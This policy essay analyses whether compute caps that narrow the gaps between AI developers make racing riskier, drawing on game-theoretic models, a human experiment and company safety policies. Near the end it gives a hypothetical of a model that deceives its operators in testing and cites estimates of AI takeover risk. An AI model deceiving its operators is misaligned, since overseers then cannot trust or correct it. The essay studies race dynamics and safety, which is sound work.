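Two states tied at 2 have less reason to take risks. If both wait, each wins half the time, so the expected loss from waiting is only *e*/2. A cautious attempt has a 3% risk of disaster, so it is worthwhile only when *pe*/2 > 0.03, which requires an enmity above 0.4.

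### One race that gets more dangerous and one that gets safer

Suppose first that enmity is 0.5. While the gap lasts, neither state uses the technology. The trailing state would probably cause a disaster if it tried, and the leader expects to master the technology first. But about 49% of the time, the trailing state catches up before the leader masters it. Both states then start using the basic version, since waiting no longer favours either. The chance that the race ends in disaster is 8% when one state is behind and 16% once they are level.

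Now suppose enmity is 0.9. The trailing state uses the basic version immediately, even though four out of five attempts that end the race end it in disaster. The leader uses the basic version too, because the trailing state might otherwise win or cause a disaster anyway. The chance of disaster is 41%. If the trailing state catches up, it still uses the basic version, but understands it well enough to cut the risk of disaster in each attempt from 12% to 3%. The overall risk falls to 16%.

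The leader takes the same precautions in both stages of the second race, so all of the improvement comes from the trailing state. In the precipice model, the leader gives up precautions as the gap narrows.

At an intermediate enmity of 0.7, the risk is about 16% whether or not the trailing state catches up, because the leader already uses the basic version while it is ahead, and the trailing state waits.

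High enmity alone doesn't make a trailing state dangerous. Suppose the basic version let a level 1 state win in 1% of its attempts instead of 3%, and a level 2 state in 10% instead of 12%. A trailing state with an enmity of 0.9 would then wait, and the risk would be about 17% instead of 41%.

The most dangerous trailing developer is therefore one that badly wants to win and has a chance only if it cuts corners. A cap that closed part of the gap with the leader could turn a hopeless competitor into such a developer, while a cap that closed the whole gap might make it careful again.

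The number of competitors also matters. When Stafford and colleagues add a third state, they find that at intermediate levels of enmity, a race with two leaders and one trailing state can be safer than one with a single leader or a three-way tie. A cap that brought only the second developer level with the leader could therefore have a different effect from one that brought every developer level.

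### How much enmity is a lot

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. How much enmity this would take depends on what they would get in return. If they had to choose between certain defeat and a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of victory, they would accept the gamble at any enmity above 0.1. The example above needs 0.8 because its gamble is much worse.

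In general, a state that is sure to lose will gamble if its enmity exceeds *r*/*p*, the share of decisive attempts that end in disaster. Predicting whether trailing developers will cut corners therefore requires judging both how dangerous the shortcut is and how much they dislike losing.

Enmity also differs between pairs of rivals. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would probably not rush to build an unsafe version first, but Russia might. Two American AI companies that compete for customers presumably mind each other's success less than the American and Chinese governments do. If so, a cap that brought American companies level would create a race closer to the first one above, in which catching up is dangerous. A cap that let China catch up with America would create one closer to the second, provided Chinese developers were already capable enough to gamble.

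That is nearly the opposite of the usual objection to a cap in Washington, which is that it would help China. But the second race became safer only because the trailing state understood the technology better by the time it caught up, and a compute cap doesn't ensure that understanding.

### Why the way a cap closes the gap matters

In the example, a state catches up by learning, and the same knowledge makes the technology more powerful and safer. Under a compute cap, a trailing developer may instead catch up by buying chips until it reaches the limit. Its models become more capable, but it doesn't necessarily learn how to control them. If it reached the leader's capability with a level 1 understanding of safety, its attempts would still have a 12% chance of disaster, and most of the improvement from 41% to 16% would disappear. Publishing the leader's safety methods would help it more than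 extra chips.

A cap also takes time to bring rivals level, and the leader can see it happening. Suppose the leader can't move beyond level 2 until its rival arrives there, after which both progress as before. Solving the example again gives these risks:

| Enmity | One state behind | States already level | Leader held back until its rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 16% | 19% |
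| 0.9 | 41% | 16% | 46% |

With an enmity of 0.5, the leader would have waited if it expected to master the technology first. When it is held back, it knows it will lose its advantage, so it uses the technology while still ahead, and the risk is higher than if the two states had started level. With an enmity of 0.9, holding the leader back gives the trailing state more time to gamble before it has learned enough to be careful.

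These figures probably overstate the harm from a real cap, because in this model holding the leader back also stops it from learning about safety. A cap on training runs would let the leader keep studying the AI systems it already has. If that research brought it closer to mastery, it would have less reason to rush.

A cap could also directly prevent the most dangerous attempts. In an example with a different technology, both states are at level 2, their enmity is 0.3, and each has a 25% chance per period of mastering the technology. An attempt with the basic version wins 45% of the time and causes a disaster 5% of the time. An attempt with the advanced version nearly always ends the race, failing harmlessly only 5% of the time.

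If the advanced version causes a disaster in 22% of attempts, the two states can settle on using the basic version, and the race ends in disaster 9% of the time. If researchers make the advanced version safer, reducing the 22% to 18%, each state prefers to use it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to 19%.

This is an example of what Stafford and colleagues call *risk compensation*. They find that when rivals aren't yet using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can help less than expected or even do harm. A compute cap that kept both states from building the advanced version would bring the risk back down to 9%. In this case, safety research therefore works better with a cap than alone.

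### Testing the idea with people

In the study mentioned earlier, Fernández Domingos and Han paid people to play a simplified version of the AI race, since the real one can't be repeated to see who cuts corners. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing against one other company.

An Unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps, compared with 1 for a Safe move, and also earned more points immediately. Each player got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

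At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose every point from it. The chance of a setback was the share of Unsafe moves the player had made, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing those points.

Unsafe play was therefore a bad idea for both players when the maximum was high. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points if the maximum was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

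Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. They found no difference (*t* = −0.01, corrected *p* = 1). From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a person's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

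The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Comparisons with this group are less reliable, partly because about 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

### What players did when they were behind

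The failure of these predictions led Fernández Domingos and Han to look at how people reacted to the state of the race. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round on. They ran it with and without each player's first-round choice, which partly accounts for some people being more reckless from the start. Positive numbers in the table mean that Unsafe choices were more likely:

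| | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rival had just chosen Unsafe | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead, after both had chosen Safe | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player had just chosen Unsafe | +0.448 (*p* = 0.016) | +0.466 (*p* = 0.011) |

The coefficients are changes in the log odds. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8, so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe 50% of the time would choose it 65% of the time. A coefficient of −0.296 multiplies the odds by about 0.74 for a player one step ahead, which would reduce 50% to 43%. A player one step behind would go from 50% to 57%.

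The effect of position is much less certain than the effect of a rival's last move. It is barely significant at the 5% level, and only when the analysis includes first-round choices. It also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and its rival Safe, the effect reverses to −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.17, so being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices.

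Simpler versions of the analysis assume that position has the same effect whatever the players have just done. In these versions, the coefficient for being ahead is positive (0.106 without first-round choices and 0.065 with them), but neither estimate is significant at the 5% level. The paper's claim that being ahead reduces Unsafe play is therefore true of some situations in the game but perhaps not of the game as a whole.

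Even the stronger result, about copying a rival, weakens in another analysis. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would make the players appear to react to each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed each pair its own baseline level of recklessness, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice fell to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). The coefficient for position was −0.286 (*p* = 0.064), about the same size as before.

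They also report that winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers. This follows from the rules of the game: everyone starts level, and each Unsafe move takes a player half a step further than a Safe one, so the outright winner is always the player who chose Unsafe more often. The finding doesn't mean that being ahead makes people reckless, and it doesn't show how a developer would behave if it were ahead because it had more chips.

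The same rule makes it hard to interpret the effect of position, because a player who is ahead has already been less careful than its rival. Including the first-round choice removes only part of this problem. A better test would give a randomly chosen player a head start, which would separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player ahead.

The setback rule also made choosing Unsafe less risky for trailing players. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who chose Unsafe and still lost faced no penalty for it. A real AI disaster could harm a losing company as much as anyone else. Trailing players may therefore have chosen Unsafe more readily than a trailing developer would. On the other hand, they were playing for only £2, while a developer might be competing for control of an industry.

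When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could even do better by losing the race. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that the only stable one at that risk was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival that always chose Unsafe, a player using this strategy stayed half a step behind for the whole race, so it lost the prize but avoided the setback.

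### What levelling would do to both rivals

Suppose the estimate of −0.296 is right and two players who are level would each choose Unsafe 50% of the time after a round in which both chose Safe. If one player were a step ahead, it would choose Unsafe 43% of the time and its rival 57%. Bringing them level would make the trailing player more careful and the leader less careful by the same amount.

If only the winner's choices matter, the effect of levelling depends on who is likely to finish first. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the eventual winner would choose Unsafe 46% of the time on average before levelling and 50% after, so levelling would do harm. If the trailing player instead has a 70% chance of overtaking, the average would fall from 53% to 50%, and levelling would help. These changes are small compared with the effect of a rival's last move, so how the two players respond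 to each other could easily matter more than the gap between them.

The reversed estimate implies the opposite for the leader. After a round in which it had chosen Unsafe and its rival Safe, a player one step ahead would choose Unsafe about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were level. Removing the lead would then make the leader choose Unsafe less often too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument about caps.

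A trailing developer can also do harm without winning. In the example with an enmity of 0.9, a state that starts behind wins only about 12% of the time but causes about 80% of the disasters. In a race like that, making the trailing side more careful is worth a lot, even if the leader becomes somewhat less careful.

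## Whether level developers can slow down together

Players in the race experiment tended to copy a rival's recklessness. Developers may also copy restraint, and they might do so more easily when they are level. The precipice model can't show this because nobody in it can respond to anyone else.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the highest level of AI capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and of the institutions that oversee AI.

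While both firms are at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. Once either is above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger stays the same or grows as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold. During a pause, the danger remains until safety catches up.

The race has no finishing line and no single prize. At every moment, each firm earns a profit of

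exp(α*A* − β*B*),

where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Suppose α = 2 and β = 1. A firm that gains 0.1 in capability earns about 22% more, and it earns about 10% less if its rival gains 0.1. If both gain 0.1, both earn about 11% more. The firms therefore have some interest in advancing together as well as in overtaking each other.

Fudenberg and Koh study a *pacing strategy*, which tells a firm what to do in every position:

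- A firm that is behind always races.
- A firm that is ahead makes its best reply to that. It may race for a while and then pause until safety or its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, it never pauses.
- Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and move along it at speed *g* once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause together until safety catches up. If they are far above it, both race, because waiting would cost too much profit and leave them in danger for a long time.

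### How much danger it takes

Whether firms follow this strategy depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make such a race worth as much to the firms as the real, changing rate does. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together. Each advances 1 − *g* faster than it would along the threshold, so profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is more profitable despite the danger.

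The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Its rival races whatever it does, so it loses (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both firms race, and they can't keep pacing from a tie on the threshold |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either both firms race or both follow the pacing strategy |
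| Above 1 | Both firms can follow the pacing strategy, but always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

More danger makes restraint easier because the firms have more to fear from a race. Faster safety progress and greater patience also help. If firms cared about the harm to everyone else as well as their own lost profits, they would slow down at lower levels of danger.

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. For two firms tied on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times their current rate of profit, and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345 times. Both firms would be 16% better off if they slowed down together, but racing is also an equilibrium because neither can bring about the better outcome alone. Tied firms may therefore slow down together or race in this model, whereas a tie in the precipice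 model without luck makes disaster certain.

### A leader deciding whether to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the difficulty with an example in which the leader is exactly on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 times the leader's current profit, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader does not slow down.

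If the rival would instead join the slowdown after catching up, slowing down is worth about 0.370. A leader that isn't sure what its rival will do should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of the rival joining is more than

(0.3448 − 0.3396)/(0.3699 − 0.3396), or about 17%.

In the example, even a little confidence in the rival could change the leader's decision, so a credible promise from the rival could be enough.

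The size of the lead matters as well. Using the same formulas for a lead of *G*, letting the rival catch up and then pacing together is worth

1/3 + e^(−6*G*)/15

times the leader's current profit. Racing is always worth about 0.345:

| Lead | Value of letting the rival catch up | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | Pace |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | Pace |
| 0.29 | 0.345 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | Race |

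A leader more than about 0.29 ahead races even when it is certain that its rival would slow down once they were level. Waiting for a distant rival to catch up takes too long, and the leader loses profit the whole time. A cap that reduced the lead from 0.5 to 0.1 would therefore make joint restraint possible. The precipice model predicts the opposite effect from a narrower gap.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no cap, but a cap would also lower the firms' top speed. If that speed is *v* instead of 1, the cutoffs become (*v* − *g*)(α − β) and (*v* − *g*)α. At *v* = 0.8, they fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.6. If the disaster rate above the threshold is always 0.9, the firms could settle into a permanent race without the cap but not with it. Even if the cap also slowed safety progress, *g*, from 0.5 to 0.4, the upper cutoff would be 0.8, still below the disaster rate. A cap that lowered *v* to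 *g* would prevent firms that start below the threshold from ever crossing it.

### Models that rivals can't see

All this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is, but companies use new AI models internally before they release them. In a variant of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that capabilities become public, earn money and create danger only after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out.

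The rival can respond by racing, but it can't take back the lead. Pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short or the danger is great. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2, a discount rate of 3 and a constant rate of disaster above the threshold, the limits are:

| Rate of disaster | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

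At a rate of 0.6, a lag of 0.1 units of time would be enough to end the firms' restraint. That is half the time the rival in the previous example needed to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research.

The inspections that enforce a compute cap would help with this too, because a large training run needs a large data centre. They would reveal less about algorithms, which a few researchers can improve without much extra compute.

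A firm may also be slow to learn that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh examine this case in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart. If the other firm finds out only after a random delay, the firm that stopped falls behind in the meantime and still faces the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

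Faster news ensures that both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. They therefore go further than they would if each saw the other stop immediately. This overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion as the average delay in the news falls.

Trust matters separately from visibility. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race forever. If trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop.

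At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm. Each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so both may wait instead of stopping. The equilibrium in which both stop immediately returns only when news travels faster still.

### What a month's delay is worth

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* extends his takeoff model to several competing companies. Each company chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning it.

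Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. In equilibrium, companies slow down until *V* falls to

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, instead of 33%.

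The formula comes from comparing what one company loses and gains by taking an extra month:

1. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs 0.25%.
2. Its rivals get a month's head start, which reduces its expected payoff by another 2.5%.
3. The delay reduces the hazard only from its own system, which is a third of the total.

One third of *V* therefore has to be at least 2.75%, so *V* has to be at least about 8.3%. A common rule that delays all three companies reduces the hazard from all their systems without changing anyone's chance of winning, so each company loses only the 0.25% from waiting. Racing companies turn down any month of delay that reduces the hazard by less than 8.3%, but under a common rule they would accept a month that reduced it by only 0.25%.

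| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The drop from 75% to 6% requires a near halt in capability research and a takeoff of almost six years. A government that accepts only one extra year would get a much smaller, though still large, drop of 28 percentage points.

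### One company's restraint and a common rule

A single company that slows down achieves much less. Gan holds one of the three at a lower level of research and calculates how the other two respond:

| Share of compute for capability research at the restrained company | Rivals' share | Risk if only that company slows | Risk if all three follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
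| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one company limits itself, its rivals slow down somewhat, but risk falls only 27% to 30% as much as it would if everyone followed the same limit. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last either, because each would gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word.

A fixed FLOP cap is at first more like restraint by one company, and becomes a common rule only once the others reach it too. A cap on the share of compute used for research binds every developer from the first day, an advantage separate from preserving the leader's margin.

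In the model, the race can also end without limits on any company. If every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI systems more capable, they all advance together, so no company can improve its chance of winning by doing more research. A company's research also makes every company's system more dangerous, including its own, so it takes the whole increase in danger into account. The threshold for accepting a month of delay falls to 0.25%, the same as under the common rule.

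Publication has to be complete and immediate to keep developers level. A company that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, and one that keeps some research private can still get ahead. Published findings would also help foreign rivals, which this model leaves out.

The race is as fast as it is because of both effects of publication, the prize for being early and the shared danger. If there were no prize but companies still counted only a third of the danger they create, the risk would be 12%. If they still competed for the prize but counted all the danger from their own research, the risk would be 33%.

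A legal minimum for safety research can make up for part of the harm from a closer race, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race. If every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. The risk doesn't fall further because companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, leaving nothing for customers. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the risk to 4.1%.

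Gan makes the same point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

These numbers are illustrative too. Gan chooses κ to produce the assumed 50% for racing companies, so the prize has to explain most of the racing. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threshold for racing companies falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the common rule reduces the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

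The companies in the model are also identical, so the race is already level and the model can't show whether a leader with a comfortable margin would be more careful.

### Agreements between countries

A common rule within one country needs a government to enforce it, whereas two countries have to enforce an agreement themselves. They can do this only if each can respond in time when the other cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time they need.

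In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time. Cheating gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a country is deterred when the chance of detection in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If inspectors find cheating at a rate of *m* per month and the other country has *w* months to respond, that requires

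*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. At the assumed cost, they will pay for a monitoring rate of at most 0.056 per month. The agreement therefore works only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that a trailing country would need about a year to catch up with a leader that has paused, and assumes that the trailing country starts six months behind. A year is long enough for the agreement to be enforceable at first. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so catching up by cheating takes less time. It would take 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, and the agreement stops being enforceable after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries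 could never make the agreement.

If the trailing country has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from breaking an agreement to slow down would require a detection rate of about 0.087 per month, which is more than the countries would pay for. Equal compute can therefore prevent an agreement that unequal compute would have allowed.

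For two countries with equal capabilities, the agreement can hold if a secret advance takes at least 6.9 months to produce a decisive lead, but not if it takes only three.

A compute cap's effect on this window depends on what it limits. A cap on the size of training runs lets both countries accumulate chips, and whichever country breaks the agreement first can use all of its chips. A cap on the number of chips would stop the window from shrinking over time, at least until better algorithms shortened it. The MIRI draft is meant to control both chips and training runs, and this model supports doing so.

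### Why some bargains need a gap

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain between a leading state and a trailing one. The trailing state gives up trying to build transformative AI, and in return the leader shares its less advanced discoveries. This resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to develop them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

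The main result in the public summary of *The IAEA Solution* is that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The trailing state would rather try to overtake if the gap is too small, while a leader too far ahead expects to win anyway and has little reason to share anything.

The preliminary draft gives an example in which the gap is the number of discoveries by which one state leads. In each period, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the decisive one. Both states accept the bargain only when the gap is two. The trailing state refuses at a gap of one, and the leader refuses at three or more. In this example, a cap that cut the gap from three to two would make a bargain possible, while one that cut it from two to one would rule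 one out.

Paying the trailing state to stay out of the race doesn't work as well as sharing discoveries with it. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it can stop paying without fear of the consequences, and the trailing state knows this in advance. Shared discoveries keep the trailing state close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement.

The upper limit on the gap disappears when ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a state that is far behind has no reason to keep spending on research and may drop out even without a bargain. A moderate gap is therefore most needed when AI is profitable along the way and the final prize is very valuable, which is roughly what AI companies expect.

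### Whether anyone can still get ahead

These models differ on whether being level is dangerous mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a developer can gain by moving first. Being level intensifies the race if a developer can still gain a lead, and ends it if none can.

The companies Gan describes are level and compete for the same prize whether they race or publish everything. They race when research can put one of them ahead and slow down when it can't. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly affects who wins.

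In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two level firms observe each other perfectly and advance at the same speed until they stop. The danger grows as they advance. With one set of illustrative numbers, they stop after about 1.0 units of time if their market shares are fixed, having run a 22% risk of disaster. If better technology also wins a larger market share, they can continue for about 3.5 units and run a 78% risk.

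In the second market, a leader whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 units, at a risk of 44%. A large margin therefore makes the leader safer there than a close rival does, but removing the reward for a lead makes both firms even safer.

A cap on the size of training runs is closer to the case where a company can still win a lead, because companies can still compete on algorithms, data and experiments. A lead in algorithms is also harder to see than a lead in chips, so a company that has slowed down has less warning that its rival is no longer doing the same.

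Such a cap might still make a head start less valuable, for example by preventing a company from using a discovery in a much larger model. In Gan's model, halving κ reduces the risk from 75% to 49%, which could outweigh the effect of adding competitors. With κ halved, four level companies would accept a month of delay if it reduced the hazard by at least 5.8%, compared with 8.3% for three companies at the original κ. The threshold would not exceed 8.3% again until there were seven companies. But nobody has measured how a cap would affect the value of a head start, and κ would rise if the cap made a small algorithmic lead decisive.

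A shared limit on capability, like the one Pachocki proposed, is closer to the case where no company can gain a lead, because a company can't use better algorithms to get past it. Companies would still need a way to check that nobody had secretly exceeded the limit.

The developers would also have to expect the limit to last. If they believe a government will lift it in two years, each has a reason to spend those years stockpiling chips and unpublished algorithms to get ahead when the limit ends.

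## The argument that a lead buys time for caution

The main argument for protecting leads is that a developer with a long lead can slow down alone, whereas evenly matched developers can slow down only if they trust one another or a government requires them all to.

Suppose a company trains a powerful model, and testing shows that it sometimes deceives its operators. Fixing it will take three months. If the nearest rival is eight months behind, the company can fix the model and still release it five months before anyone else. But if the lead is only a week, the rival will release its own model long before the repair is complete. The company loses first place, and it may not have made anyone safer, because a rival that used similar methods may well have built a model with the same fault.

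Even a company that cared only about safety could therefore decide that stopping was pointless in a close race. With a long lead, stopping determines whether the world's first system of that kind has been tested. The company can also study the model that worries it, and use that model for safety research before anyone else has a similar one. The precipice model doesn't account for these effects of a lead.

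### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the precipice report, gave an early version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed the closeness of a race among the factors that determine how much competitors put speed before safety. He also pointed out that the fear of being overtaken is enough to cause a race. A lead therefore gives the leader time for caution only if it knows it is ahead. The Allies, for example, hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one.

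Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to national strategy in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States to be far enough ahead of China to use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave enough time for that, but one or two months would be too short. *Against racing to AGI* describes the essay as reportedly influential in US policy circles.

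Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, treats the leader's willingness to use its lead for safety as a separate question. His post *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes what could be done about AI with unintended goals at different levels of political will. Plan A is an international agreement to slow down for perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the US government helps American companies stay ahead, which gives them one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the government does little, but the leading company is two to nine months ahead of less careful rivals and will use much of that lead for safety. In Plan D, the leading company won't use its lead this way, and only 10 to 30 of its employees take the danger seriously.

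Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 13% in Plan B, 20% in Plan C and 45% in Plan D. These are personal judgments, but if they are roughly right, a leader's willingness to use its lead (the difference between Plans C and D) matters much more than the extra year or two that a government could add (the difference between Plans B and C).

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, applies the argument to countries. It argues that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper proposes tighter controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models, which might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then match the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030, giving democracies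 "breathing room" to set rules.

Anthropic would gain commercially from these policies because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. The paper also attributes America's lead mostly to compute, and a common compute cap would remove that kind of lead.

### A budget in months

The benefit of a lead depends on how many months it lasts, what share of those months the leader will use for safety work, and how much each month of that work reduces the risk.

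The leader in the earlier example was 8 months ahead without a cap and 4.4 months ahead with one. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if it releases its system immediately, and each month of testing and repair removes 5% of the remaining risk. This is about the average rate assumed in Gan's takeoff model for a year's pause. If the leader gives up half its lead to do this work, it pauses for 4 months without a cap and 2.2 months with one.

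| Share of the lead given up | Risk with an 8-month lead | Risk with a 4.4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.2% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 16.3% | 17.9% |
| 100% | 13.3% | 16.0% |

The shorter lead raises the risk by 1.6 percentage points if the leader would have given up half of its lead for caution. If it would have given up only a tenth, the cap takes away very little caution.

Eight months is also generous for a single company. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that gave up half of a three-month lead would get six weeks, which is the minimum delay Anthropic announced in November 2026. Amodei called that delay "substantial" because leads are so short.

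If three American companies are a few weeks apart, the leader can't pause for long without losing first place, even if China is two years behind all of them. The *2028* paper shows how the United States might gain a long lead over China, but an American company could use that lead for caution only if its American rivals slowed down too.

### What copying does to the budget

Theft and imitation shorten leads. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the United States, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow. Part of this estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which calculates that the top American companies' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies close about half of that lead through *distillation* (training a model on the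 outputs of a better one).

Besides using distillation, a company that follows the leader can save effort by waiting a few months to buy the same training data and practice tasks much more cheaply, and by copying methods others have already shown to work.

But followers soon run out of new things to copy once the leader stops. The AI Futures Project estimates that each month American companies stopped would use up only a third to two thirds of a month of their lead over China. The budget is therefore the time a rival would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped, which can be longer than the measured lead. The gap between the two figures is presumably smaller when the rival is another American company, because American companies have more compute and rely less on copying.

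ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute shortens the lead by fewer months than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three. A cap low enough to bind both countries, however, would remove the whole 16-fold advantage.

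### Company policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have made some of their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Until February 2026, it also included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

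If a compute cap brought a rival level with Anthropic, the company's policy would no longer commit it to pausing. This is unusually direct support for the claim that a smaller gap lowers safety investment. But the policy describes what Anthropic has promised, and the company can do more, as it did when it postponed training in November with rivals only a few months away.

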